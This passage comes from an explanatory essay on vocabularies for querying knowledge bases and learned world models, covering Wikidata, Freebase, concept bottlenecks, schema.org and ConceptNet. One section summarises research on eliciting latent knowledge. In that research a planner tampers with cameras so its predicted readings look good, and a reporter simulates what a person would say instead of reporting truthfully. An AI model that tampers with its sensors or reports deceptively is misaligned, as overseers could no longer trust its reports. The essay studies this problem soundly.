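Since 2023 a volunteer group, the Ontology Cleaning Task Force, has documented problem classes and coordinated repairs to those with the widest effects. Peng and colleagues write that such work is slow because it depends on individual commitment and on consensus among editors.

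### A clean-up by language models

In WiCleanData, Peng and colleagues tried to do the repairs automatically. They first left out Wikidata's scholarly articles (more than a billion facts), entities without an English label, and links to identifiers in other databases. Most of the entities without an English label were stars, galaxies and Wikimedia categories, but the rule would also exclude a village festival that has only a Portuguese name. About 50 million entities and 450 million facts remained.

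They next removed classes with no instances at any level below them. They also removed almost all metaclasses, which are classes whose instances are themselves classes, and nearly all the categories that Wikidata had imported from BFO. Then three language models from different developers checked each remaining subclass link. For a link from class *a* to class *b*, each model received the labels and descriptions and answered whether *a* is a subclass of *b* and whether *b* is a subclass of *a*. The program ignored a model's answers if its confidence in either was too low, and took a majority vote.

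| Is *a* a subclass of *b*? | Is *b* a subclass of *a*? | Verdict | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | confirmed | kept the link |
| yes | yes | equivalent | merged the classes |
| no | yes | reversed | cut the link, or merged the classes if a cut would disconnect anything from the top |
| no | no | irrelevant | cut the link, unless that would strand more than three classes |

The link from "video work" to "video recording" received two "no" answers, so the program cut it and films were no longer classed as conditions. The third row could cause trouble for a vocabulary like the one in Ada's example. If an editor had entered "paid worker" as a subclass of "employee", which is the wrong way round, and "paid worker" had no other link to the top, the program would merge the two classes. Nobody could then ask about paid workers who are not employees.

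The program then simplified each property's constraints by grouping permitted classes that lay close together in the hierarchy. It replaced a group with a common ancestor if that ancestor added fewer than about 2% more instances. For "notable work", this turned "human" and "animal actor" into "individual animal", which covers Max but also every racehorse and zoo panda in Wikidata. The replacement stayed under the 2% limit because Wikidata lists so many more humans than other animals.

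Finally, the program kept each fact whose subject and value fitted the new type constraints. About 420 million facts passed, or 93% of those left after the first exclusions. Passing is only weak evidence that a fact is true. A false statement that Bo's employer is the bakery would pass, because Bo is a human and the bakery is an organisation.

The missing 7% is about 30 million facts, five times the estimated number of type violations in Wikidata. The two figures may cover different statements, but the gap suggests that the clean-up removed many facts that violated no Wikidata constraint. Some of these losses were harmless, because the program drops a statement of an item's class when another statement implies it. Other facts probably failed the program's checks because it had removed the item's class.

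The classes shrank much more than the facts, from 4.2 million to 35,000. Although 93% of the original classes had no instances, about 290,000 did, and only about 34,000 classes with instances remain. The program removed or merged the rest, including specific classes without a Wikipedia page, and moved many of their instances to a broader class. A user can still find one of these items, but can't query for all items of that specific kind.

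Peng and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Removing metaclasses lost some useful ones, such as "type of chemical entity", whose instances in Wikidata include actual molecules. The models also judged each link separately, so errors can build up along a chain. WiCleanData correctly classifies a book as a kind of communications medium, but a longer chain also makes it a kind of state.

WiCleanData did about as well as Wikidata or better on most of the standard tasks tested, which use such databases as background knowledge. The main exception was sorting entities into groups, where one score fell from 0.197 to 0.114 for entities in the database. These tests measure average usefulness, and Peng and colleagues don't report checking a sample of the models' verdicts against human judgement, so the error rate for the links is unknown.

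### What survived OpenCyc and Freebase

Cycorp first released OpenCyc in 2002 with 6,000 concepts. The last version, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, most of which only placed things in classes. When Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, the company said that such fragments of Cyc had led to divergence and that people mistook OpenCyc for the whole system. Existing copies still worked, and Forbus published an introduction to the OpenCyc ontology two years later. But users could expect no further corrections from Cycorp, and anyone who had linked data to OpenCyc's web addresses was left with broken links.

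Freebase's users got more help when it closed. Metaweb launched the public database in 2007, Google bought Metaweb in 2010, and Freebase became read-only on 31 March 2015. Google offered its contents to Wikidata. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016) describe the transfer in *From Freebase to Wikidata*. Several of them worked on it at Google.

| | In Freebase | Matched or transferable |
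|---|---|---|
| Topics | 48 million | 4.56 million (9.5%) |
| Properties | about 37,700 | about 360 (1%) |
| Facts, without labels, identifiers and the like | 442 million | 14 million new statements for Wikidata |

The last row makes the loss look worse than it was. Freebase often stored a fact twice, once in each direction. It also needed more than six facts to record Barack Obama's presidency, which Wikidata records in one statement with qualifiers. Many unmatched topics were musical recordings and book numbers that fell outside Wikidata's criteria for inclusion. The matched topics were also better documented, averaging 13.9 facts each against 5.7 for the rest. Even for matched topics, Pellissier Tanon and colleagues could produce a Wikidata statement for only about a quarter of the facts. The share was about nine in ten for the small set of facts that people had reviewed by hand, perhaps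 because these used common properties such as date of birth.

Some Freebase and Wikidata properties looked equivalent but weren't. Freebase's "parents" included step-parents, while Wikidata has separate properties for father and mother. The transfer program chose between them by the parent's gender, so it could propose a stepfather as a father. Freebase also didn't record whether a date followed the Julian or the Gregorian calendar, which differ by 10 to 13 days for most dates since 1582, so the team dropped exact dates before 1920.

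Wikidata's editors judged Freebase's quality too low for a direct import. Freebase classed the city of Boston as a person, for example. The editors also wanted sources, which Freebase had rarely stored. The team therefore built a tool that showed editors one proposed statement at a time to approve or reject. By January 2016, just over a hundred people had made about 90,000 decisions, and the tool offered 14 million statements.

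Replacing a vocabulary used only to ask questions should be easier, because there are no stored facts to move. Developers can ask the same model the old questions and their new equivalents, then compare the answers. They would still have to work out which predicates correspond, and the step-parents would cause the same trouble. If an old question had no new equivalent, developers would have no later answers to compare with the earlier ones.

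### Asking the same question in two different years

A database query for the number of planets in the solar system would have returned nine in 2005 and eight in 2007, because in August 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Shenoy and colleagues mention that Wikidata's editors deprecated the claim that Pluto is a planet. Editors use the deprecated rank both for superseded claims and for old mistakes, and neither category quite fits a claim that was correct under the definition of its time. Adding an end date would be no better, since it would suggest that Pluto itself changed.

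Developers who question a world model repeatedly to see whether its beliefs have changed can expect the same problem. Suppose that in 2026 the comment on employsIn covers only people on the organisation's payroll, and in 2027 somebody extends it to include agency staff. The old model gave a probability of 0.10 that Ada was an employee of the hospital in 2024 and 0.55 that she was an agency nurse. A newer model, which has more evidence about her, gives 0.25 and 0.50. These numbers are also invented.

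| | Payroll only (version 1) | Payroll and agency staff (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 2027 model | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A developer who asks employsIn(StMarys, Ada, 2024) each year records 0.10 and then 0.75, and may conclude that the model has changed its mind about Ada. Writing $P_{m,v}$ for the answer of model $m$ under version $v$, the change has two parts:

$$P_{2027,2} - P_{2026,1} = \underbrace{(P_{2027,2} - P_{2027,1})}_{\text{definition: } 0.50} + \underbrace{(P_{2027,1} - P_{2026,1})}_{\text{model: } 0.15}.$$

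Changing the definition first and the model second gives 0.55 and 0.10 instead. Either way, the definition accounts for most of the change.

Versioning makes this calculation possible. If the vocabulary keeps every old definition under its own name, such as employsIn_v1, developers can put the old question to the new model and compare 0.10 with 0.25. They need to version the whole vocabulary, because a predicate's meaning can change even when nobody has edited its entry. If someone extends the class of organisations to include households, employsIn begins to cover childminders. Such changes are common in Wikidata, where new links in the class hierarchy helped clear about a third of the type violations that disappeared between 2019 and 2023.

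Old versions don't help if the earlier answers came from an undocumented definition, or if the developers merged two classes without recording how they differed. Versioning also tracks only the text of a definition, and the meaning of that text can change. If a court ruled that agency nurses are employees of the hospitals where they work, a comment that said "employees under national law" would cover Ada without anyone editing it.

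A new model may also interpret an unchanged comment differently from the old one. Developers could check for this with control questions about cases where the facts are settled and only the interpretation of the predicate is in doubt, such as a nurse whose contract with an agency is on file. If the answer to a control question changes between models while the comment stays the same, the new model probably interprets the predicate differently.

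## Tying predicates to a learned world model

Control questions can show that a new model reads a comment differently from an old one, but not how a model attaches meaning to a symbol. Cyc's builders never had to solve that problem, because people supplied the meaning when they entered facts and when they read answers. Cyc could return the answer that St Mary's employed Bo without containing anything that represented employment itself.

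A learned world model holds whatever it has learned about Ada in its activations, the thousands of numbers a neural network computes between input and output, rather than in stored sentences. Nobody decided what each number should stand for, so someone has to build a function that takes the activations, an organisation and a person, and returns the probability that the organisation employs the person. Researchers call this grounding the predicate "employs".

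The activations may not contain a concept that matches the predicate. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language models, BERT and ELMo, by having a classifier sort examples into groups not defined in advance. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others reflected distinctions that the standard labels lack, such as large versus small numbers. A model could likewise group people by how often they are at a hospital without representing who pays them.

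### Training on labelled examples

In the most direct method, people mark pairs such as St Mary's and Bo true or false according to the predicate's comment. Developers then fit a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts the marks from the model's activations. Each example applies the predicate to a particular pair in the actual world, which axioms can't do. But an example separates two readings of the predicate only if the pair is true under one and false under the other.

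Suppose the comment means "pays the wages of" but the probe has learned "directs the paid work of". In a test set of 1,000 pairs, perhaps 30 involve agency staff, and the two readings agree on the other 970. The probe scores 97%, and its developers will probably attribute the errors to noise, even though the probe is wrong on every pair involving agency staff. Testing 100 such pairs would reveal the mistake, whereas another 100 random pairs would add only about three of them.

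Human labels are expensive, so some developers have a language model write them. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes developers for training on these labels as if all of them were certain. The probe would learn the labelling model's interpretation of "employs" for agency nurses, whatever that is.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out another limit in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs. A probe shows that a piece of information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it. This matters less to a payroll clerk who wants the best available estimate than to someone who wants to know why the model forecast a staff shortage.

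*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to ground tens of thousands of words without human labels. For each word or phrase, the method generates 200 openings that it would naturally complete, runs them through the model, and summarises the resulting activations as one fixed direction. Later activations that point the same way count as a sign of that concept. The paper separates two requirements, that the list contains the concept and that the reader scores it accurately. The predicate "employs" adds a third, that the reader can tell who employs whom, because a direction for "employer" could show only that a text involves employment. That direction would also mix whatever senses of the word the openings used.

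### Statements as hidden variables

Scientist AI, the proposal described at the start, treats the truth of each statement as a hidden variable that helps to explain what people wrote. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that Ada worked on the ward on 5 March. The rota lists a nurse 95% of the time if she worked and 10% of the time if she didn't. Once the model sees Ada's name on the rota, the probability becomes

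$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10} \approx 0.96.$$

This calculation does not determine what the variable means. If the variable stood for "Ada was absent" and the numbers were swapped to match, the model would predict the rota equally well. In the Scientist AI design, the variable's meaning comes from the wording of the statement and from records in which someone measured the fact directly, such as a log from the ward's door. The method therefore still depends on how the model interprets the words, but developers can check that interpretation where such records exist.

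Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a working system with a similar part. Their language model contains a layer in which each listed concept is either present or absent at each token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody labels the tokens. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, and training compares them with the model's probability for the whole passage:

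$$P_c = 1 - \prod_{t}\,(1 - p_{c,t}),$$

where $p_{c,t}$ is the probability that concept $c$ is present at token $t$. One token at 0.9 and the rest at zero gives a passage probability of 0.9. So do two tokens at about 0.68 each, and so do 100 tokens at about 0.023 each. The label can't distinguish these cases, so other parts of the training have to settle where in the passage the concept lies.

The finished model, Steerling-8B, uses more than 33,000 concepts that a program extracted from millions of documents. Guide Labs' examples include gradient descent, state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. These are topics without arguments, so they could show that a passage is about nursing agencies, but not that a particular agency sends Ada to St Mary's.

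### World models written in a formal language

Another route is to write the world model in a formal language, so that nobody has to search a network for the concepts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of such designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification defines which behaviour is acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which need not be complete but should include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where exact detail isn't feasible.

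Suppose an AI system plans the rotas at St Mary's, and the specification requires two nurses on the ward at all times. If the world model assumes that everyone on the rota turns up, a verifier can prove that a rota with two names is safe, and the ward will still be short on a night when one nurse is ill. A better model might allow each nurse a 3% chance of absence. With three names on the rota, the chance of having fewer than two nurses is then

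$$3 \times 0.03^2 \times 0.97 + 0.03^3 \approx 0.0026,$$

or about one night in 380. That figure assumes independent absences, so it would be far too low during a flu outbreak. The proof would contain no mistake. The error would lie in what "on the rota" stood for.

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Its original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use formal world models to check what other AI systems do. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, said in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that training work and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple's successor, Nora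 Ammann, adds in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the call that opened in September 2026 is for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack the software. The programme is due to end in 2027.

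Ammann argues in the thesis that fixing any single modelling language would limit the possible applications too early. She aims for a "meta-ontology", a common base on which people can define a language for each application, rather than a standard list of predicates. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases, which defines what a table is and leaves the column names to whoever builds the database. If the programme succeeds, a hospital could write precise rules about employment and have AI agents prove things from them, but people would still have to decide what "employs" covers.

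Ammann accepts this, writing that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit. Writing the models also still takes work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier version of the programme page, reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry for its models of supply chains. AI agents can now draft much of the formal text, so the work should be faster than Cyc's was. Cybersecurity may also be an easier subject for formal symbols, since a variable in a program refers to a definite place in a computer's memory, though ARIA says it chose the subject for its urgency and quick feedback.

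### When a translation must exist

If nobody writes the model by hand, a predicate can be grounded only if the learned model contains something that corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one model can be sure of this about another. They consider two models that predict the same observations with the same probabilities but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They divide the observations into parts, and both models use latents that make the parts independent of one another. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

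- Once its value is known, the parts are independent, so it accounts for everything that connects them.
- Each part is enough by itself to work out its value.

If a latent in the first model is natural, it must be a function of the second model's latents, so it can be translated into them. Without naturality or some further assumption, a second model could predict equally well and allow no translation.

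To see why, suppose Ada's tax record and her bank statement each show whether the hospital paid her as an employee, and the two always agree. Payroll status is then a natural latent of the first model. Given any state of the second model's latents, let $p$ be the probability that the tax record shows her on the payroll. The bank statement must show the same with probability $p$, since the documents always agree. The two documents are independent given that state, so they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.82 at $p = 0.9$ and equals 1 only if $p$ is 0 or 1. So the second model's latents must determine whether she was on the payroll, however strange its other concepts are. Real documents contain errors, but the theorem still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

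The result favours narrow predicates. Tax records and bank statements both show who pays Ada, and the rotas for any two weeks both show who directs her work. "Works for" combines these two relations, and neither the pay documents nor the rotas are enough to determine it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another model has anything corresponding to it. Even a narrow predicate may not match the natural latent exactly. If the tax records and bank statements also show Ada's salary, payroll status alone no longer accounts for the connection between them, and the natural latent is status and salary together.

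The theorem also doesn't show how to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell write that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem doesn't guarantee truth either. If the ward's rota, the agency's invoice and the pay office's file all copy one false entry, the natural latent of the three documents is that entry, even if Ada was at home.

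### What is so and what a person would say

The false entry is a small version of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe for advanced AI in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever happens. The model may well represent the tampering, because the tampering explains the footage it predicts. The problem is to train a "reporter", a second system that reads the model's internal state and answers people's questions about it truthfully.

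The developers want a direct translator, which finds the model's own estimate and puts it into human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person would say from the available evidence. The table compares the two on a question about who was on the ward, labelled by people who have only the rota.

| Case | On the ward? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
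|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo is on the rota and works | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cleo is not on the rota and stays at home | no | no | no | no |
| Ada is on the rota, but the agency sends nobody | no | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, the translator and the simulator get the same score. If the data also include mislabelled cases like Ada's, training favours the simulator.

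The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, studies such problems as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The report considers several ways to enrich the training data and concludes that none of them solves the problem. The remaining task is ontology identification, which means finding out how a model's concepts correspond to human ones.

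The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize contest for new methods, and its *ELK prize results* includes a good example of an exchange between a builder and a breaker. A human simulator answers using only what the person knows, so its answers should vary less than a translator's. A builder might therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The breaker responds with a simulator that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers. Where the rota would leave a person 70% sure that the answer is yes, this reporter says yes about 70% of the time, so its answers vary as much as the developers hoped but add no information about the ward.

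The breaker deliberately constructs worst cases, so they don't show that training usually produces a simulator. A developer can also reduce the risk by labelling only things that somebody has measured well. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that true answers about those things don't guarantee honest answers about others.

*ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes putting a question-and-answer step between a model's input and its prediction, so that the model has to work through human concepts. A human simulator in that step would throw away information the model needs, which would make the model's predictions worse. The proposal assumes that human concepts can capture all the information the prediction requires, and researchers have tested that assumption on smaller tasks.

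### Networks that must answer through a list

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a fixed list of human concepts in the middle. One part of the network takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores each concept, such as black wings. A second part predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can correct a score and see how the answer changes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes some recent decision software as having the same structure. A language model answers a fixed set of questions about a case, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, so the questions serve as the concepts.

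The main test used pictures of fictional robots whose type depended on their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule, so they knew the complete list of concepts. They compared that list with the one annotators would write after seeing only six of the ten foot shapes. The table gives accuracy after someone corrected every score.

| List of concepts | Robots with familiar feet | Robots with new feet |
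|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 91% |
| Written from the sample | 92% | 77% |

Each of the ten foot shapes was either pointy or flat, and only that property of the feet mattered to the robot's type. The annotators' list had a concept for each of six shapes but none for "pointy". For a robot with new feet, all six concepts were false, so correcting them could not add the missing information about whether the feet were pointy. An ordinary network without a concept list scored 88% overall. The bottleneck model scored higher than that with the complete list and about two points lower with the annotators' list.

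Complete lists can help a great deal. The same benchmark includes Sudoku boards, which are valid if 27 conditions hold, one for each row, column and block. With 99% accuracy required on the boards a model decided without human help, the standard bottleneck model could decide 80% of boards and the ordinary network 3%. But if a model has a 1% chance of misjudging each condition, independently, it misjudges at least one on 24% of boards. With a 3% chance, it does so on 56%. Errors would accumulate in the same way in a guardrail that combines many formal queries.

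An incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy more on real photographs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained models to identify bird species through only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck model was right 47.6% of the time. Adding 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts raised this to 73.3%, with concept scores about as accurate as the strict model's.

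The extra numbers are an open side channel. Information can also leak through the listed concepts. If black wings are present either way, a score of 0.81 or 0.83 makes no difference to a reader, but the second part of the network can use that gap as a code for a hooked beak. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the usual definition of this leakage, which compares how much a concept's score $\hat C_i$ reveals about the final answer $Y$ with how much the concept's true value $C_i$ reveals:

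$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as any accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to concept lists that don't fully determine the answer, and considers such lists normal in practice.

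Leakage can make a model perform worse when given correct information. When Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model write the list of robot concepts, the standard bottleneck model scored 73%. Its score fell to 64% when they replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, and fell by a similar amount when they rounded its predictions to yes or no. The bottleneck model had been relying on information in the exact decimals.

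Researchers disagree about how to handle leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds training penalties that reduce it on three image datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to remove all of it is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. He wants the extra information in a separate component, so that correcting a concept changes only that concept. This mostly worked in his bird models. The leaky model and the strict one shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important concepts for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the strict model.

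The side channel seems the better choice for questioning a world model. A clerk who asks about Ada needs an accurate answer for employsIn, but doesn't need the listed predicates to explain everything the model does. Codes hidden in the scores would be worse than an incomplete list, since the clerk would read 0.55 as doubt even if it encoded something else. These codes arise when developers train the answers together with a later step that uses them, such as a guardrail, so they are less likely in a model that only answers questions.

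Steerling-8B applies the side channel at a larger scale, with unlabelled concepts alongside its 33,000 listed ones. Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without the concept layer and found that the layer lowered accuracy by a small, constant amount regardless of size. Guide Labs' summary post, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks and claims that it beats models trained on comparable budgets. It beats two models that used about twice its computing power, but a third, LLaDA 8B, averaged 61.8. Madsen and colleagues wrote both the system and the tests of its interpretability.

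An unlisted concept can also make the listed ones seem to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distance from each pole. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, yet a traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both, because depth is missing from the list. The paper defines frustration for two listed concepts and one unlisted direction in the network's activations. It occurs when the relation between the listed concepts is positive and the product of their relations to the unlisted direction is negative, or the other way round.

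Ada's case fits the definition. At a hospital, "pays the wages of" and "directs the work of" usually go together, so their relation is positive. Coming through an agency goes with "directs the work of" and against "pays the wages of", so the product of the three signs is negative. A developer who measured this could learn that a predicate was missing without having thought of agency nurses. Parisini and colleagues' measure detected the missing depth in 50 simulations of a round Earth, compared with 50 of a flat one, while an ordinary geometric comparison did not. Their measure needs a specific prediction task, so applying it to a general vocabulary would take further work.

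### A well-formed question about the wrong concept

The table compares who does each job in Cyc and in a learned model that people question through a vocabulary.

| Job | In Cyc | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts | staff | training |
| Writing inference rules | staff | training |
| Defining the predicates | staff | people |
| Connecting a symbol to what it stands for | anyone who wrote or read a statement | a probe, a hidden variable or the model's reading of a comment |

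Most of the labour that went into Cyc went into the first two rows. The last row describes a failure that Cyc did not have. A user can pick employsIn, the right predicate, and write the formula correctly, and the model can have accurate information about Ada. But if employsIn has been grounded as "appears on the hospital's rota", the answer will still be about 0.6 when it should be 0.10. A user who doubted one of Cyc's answers could look at the facts and rules behind it, find the statement about Ada, and see who had entered it. A probe returns only a number, with no facts or rules to inspect.

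Developers can look for this failure by grounding the same predicate in two ways, for example with a probe trained on labelled pairs and with a plain question that includes the comment. If the two answers differ sharply for agency staff but agree for everyone else, at least one grounding has captured the wrong concept. Even if they agree throughout, both could be simulating the same mistaken person. Developers need independently measured cases, such as Ada's absence from the door log on 5 March, to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. They will have few such cases for matters like intentions, where the model's own estimate would be most valuable.

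## Vocabularies that can grow

Control questions and door logs can only test predicates that somebody has already written. Users will keep asking about relations that are missing from the list, so developers may want a vocabulary that can grow. Four questions help to compare the ways of growing one:

- Can people express a question that nobody planned for?
- Will two people read a term alike?
- Can a program check terms against each other?
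- Does a term's meaning stay stable?

### A small core with extensions

Schema.org is a vocabulary that website owners use to label what is on their pages. The owner of a concert page can mark it as an event with a name, a place and a start date. Search engines read the labels and may show the details beside the search result. *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* (Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, 2015) describes schema.org's first four years. Guha had co-led Cyc and worked out its logic of contexts, but schema.org reverses many of Cyc's choices.

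Lenat's group recorded general knowledge and expected applications to follow, whereas Schema.org started from an existing application. Yahoo and Google were already using labels on web pages to add details to their search results. But each subject, such as recipes, had its own vocabulary, and the search engines recommended different ones, so most site owners labelled nothing. In 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo launched Schema.org to give site owners a single vocabulary.

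Cyc's staff wrote the facts, whereas schema.org's editors write only the terms and leave the facts to site owners. Schema.org's class hierarchy is meant to help people browse, not to represent common sense. Properties can apply to several unrelated classes, so startDate works for events, reservations and offers without an artificial class of everything that can start. Publishers can describe a person or place without using a shared name for it, and search engines work out whether two pages describe the same one. Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc relied on staff copying and editing existing entries. Guha and colleagues found that web developers work the same way and rarely read long specifications, so they wrote schema.org's documentation as a set of recipes.

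The vocabulary has stayed small. The 2026 counts come from schema.org's page *Schemas*.

| Year | Classes | Relations | Relations added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 297 | 187 | |
| 2015 | 638 | 965 | about 195 |
| 2026 | 823 | 1,529 | about 50 |

Cyc had about 42,500 predicates by 2017. Schema.org needs far fewer because it covers only what websites publish and search engines use, and because specialists can extend it. A car has hundreds of attributes, for example, so the core includes a few and extensions cover the rest. The project reviews some extensions itself, and other organisations run their own. A site owner who can't wait for an extension can use PropertyValue, which holds any name and any value. It can express almost anything, but nobody else knows what the name means.

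By 2015, 31% of a sample of 10 billion web pages carried schema.org labels. Schema.org is far more widely used than Cyc ever was, though much of that is due to search engines' backing and website software that adds labels automatically. Most of its terms are still rare. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that Google found 4,587 property names in use, of which 3,779 appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains. The total is three times the official number of properties, perhaps because it includes retired or misspelled names. Even if the 808 more common names are all official, they make up only about half of the official list. But a rare term isn't necessarily useless. *About Usage Statistics*, schema.org's guide to the data, points out that medical terms are rare partly because medical websites are.

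Popular terms can also be vague. The property *worksFor* appears on between 1 and 10 million domains, but is defined only as "Organizations that the person works for." That is as vague as Wikidata's "employer", so the answer for Ada could again lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.85. This vagueness does little harm in a search result, but it would do more in a formal query, where the user expects the symbol to have a precise meaning.

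Programs can check little of this. Patel-Schneider, in *Analyzing Schema.org* (2014), called the published definition "incomplete and contradictory" and wrote a formal version to fill the gaps. One difficulty is that a property can allow several types of value. An author may be a person or an organisation, so a program that reads "author: St Mary's" on a leaflet can't tell which St Mary's is. If the property allowed only organisations, the program could conclude that St Mary's is one, but it would have to withdraw that conclusion if somebody later allowed persons too. Site owners can also enter plain text as the value of any property, and the text "St Mary's" doesn't identify a particular hospital.

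Schema.org's editors protect existing meanings fairly well. According to *How We Work*, they almost never delete a term without pointing to a replacement, and they keep dated copies of each release. But they also widen definitions over time. Librarians wanted to use "offer" for lending books, so the editors clarified that an offer need not involve payment. A program that had treated every offer as a sale would then have started counting library loans as sales. Guha and colleagues add that once millions of sites use a term, changing it much becomes impractical. A vague definition is therefore hard to fix once the term is widely used.

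### Plain sentences as the units

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab that ran from 1999 to 2016, let volunteers enter facts as English sentences, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm", instead of in a formal vocabulary. More than 15,000 volunteers contributed over a million English statements. Cyc's staff had needed about 100 person-years to write a similar number of axioms, though a sentence takes much less work than an axiom.

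ConceptNet turns such sentences into links between phrases, using a short list of relations such as UsedFor and PartOf. It later added material from dictionaries and OpenCyc, and its 2017 version had about 21 million links. Users get a large store of associations but lose most of the reasoning that Cyc's axioms allowed.

*Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when a program tries to reason with the links anyway. ConceptNet records that an elephant has a trunk and that a spare tyre is found in a trunk, so a program that follows both links will infer that a spare tyre can be found in an elephant. ConceptNet also lists trees, gardens and the Bible as places to find a snake, with similar scores. The scores mostly reflect how many contributors entered a statement, and that number is usually one.

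Nguyen and colleagues also describe a trade-off between avoiding duplicates and covering more knowledge. If contributors can phrase relations freely, "a bus is used for transporting people" and "a bus carries passengers" become two unrelated facts. A short fixed list of relations removes many such duplicates but excludes much of what people want to record. With ConceptNet's relations, for example, "nurses work at hospitals", "hospitals employ nurses" and "nurses have jobs in hospitals" might all become a single link that places nurses in hospitals but omits that the hospitals employ them.

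ASCENT++ extracts free-form phrases from 365 million web pages and groups similar ones. It keeps details such as time, place and purpose in separate slots, much like Wikidata's qualifiers, and can also translate its statements into ConceptNet's relations. Human judges preferred the resulting collection of 2 million statements about 10,000 concepts to earlier automatically built ones. Grouping by similarity is riskier for a query vocabulary, because phrases such as "pays the nurses" and "manages the nurses" appear in similar texts, and merging them would remove the distinction that matters for Ada.

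Plain sentences are more attractive now than they were in 1999 because a learned model can interpret them without a parser or a list of relations, as in the Scientist AI design. However, if the English is vague or ambiguous, the meaning is still unclear.

### Predicates on demand

A middle option between a fixed list of predicates and free text is to have a language model write a predicate whenever a question needs one. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong et al., 2023) uses a language model to translate English into a probabilistic program that describes a small world, such as a family tree or a tug-of-war contest. A separate inference method then calculates the answer. The language model can also translate a definition into code, so the vocabulary grows with the conversation.

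The user can inspect the definition, which is better than getting only an answer, but the model may define the same term differently in the next conversation. If two clerks ask who worked for the hospital in 2024, the model might define "worked for" by the payroll for one and by the ward rota for the other. Both questions would be precise, but the clerks would get different lists of names. Saving every definition for reuse would avoid this, but the collection would soon fill with near-synonyms like those that troubled users of ResearchCyc.

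In *KNOW*, Bendiken (2024) objects to software developers making up properties when they first need them. He proposes a vocabulary that people design for language models to write in, covering places, events, people and groups. He thinks language models already hold much of the common sense that Cyc's staff recorded.

KNOW has direct terms for relations such as father, uncle and niece, so a program can look up an uncle without first finding a parent and then that parent's brothers. But the direct term leaves open whether an aunt's husband counts as an uncle, while defining an uncle as a parent's brother would explicitly exclude him. Bendiken reports no test of whether different models use KNOW's terms in the same way.

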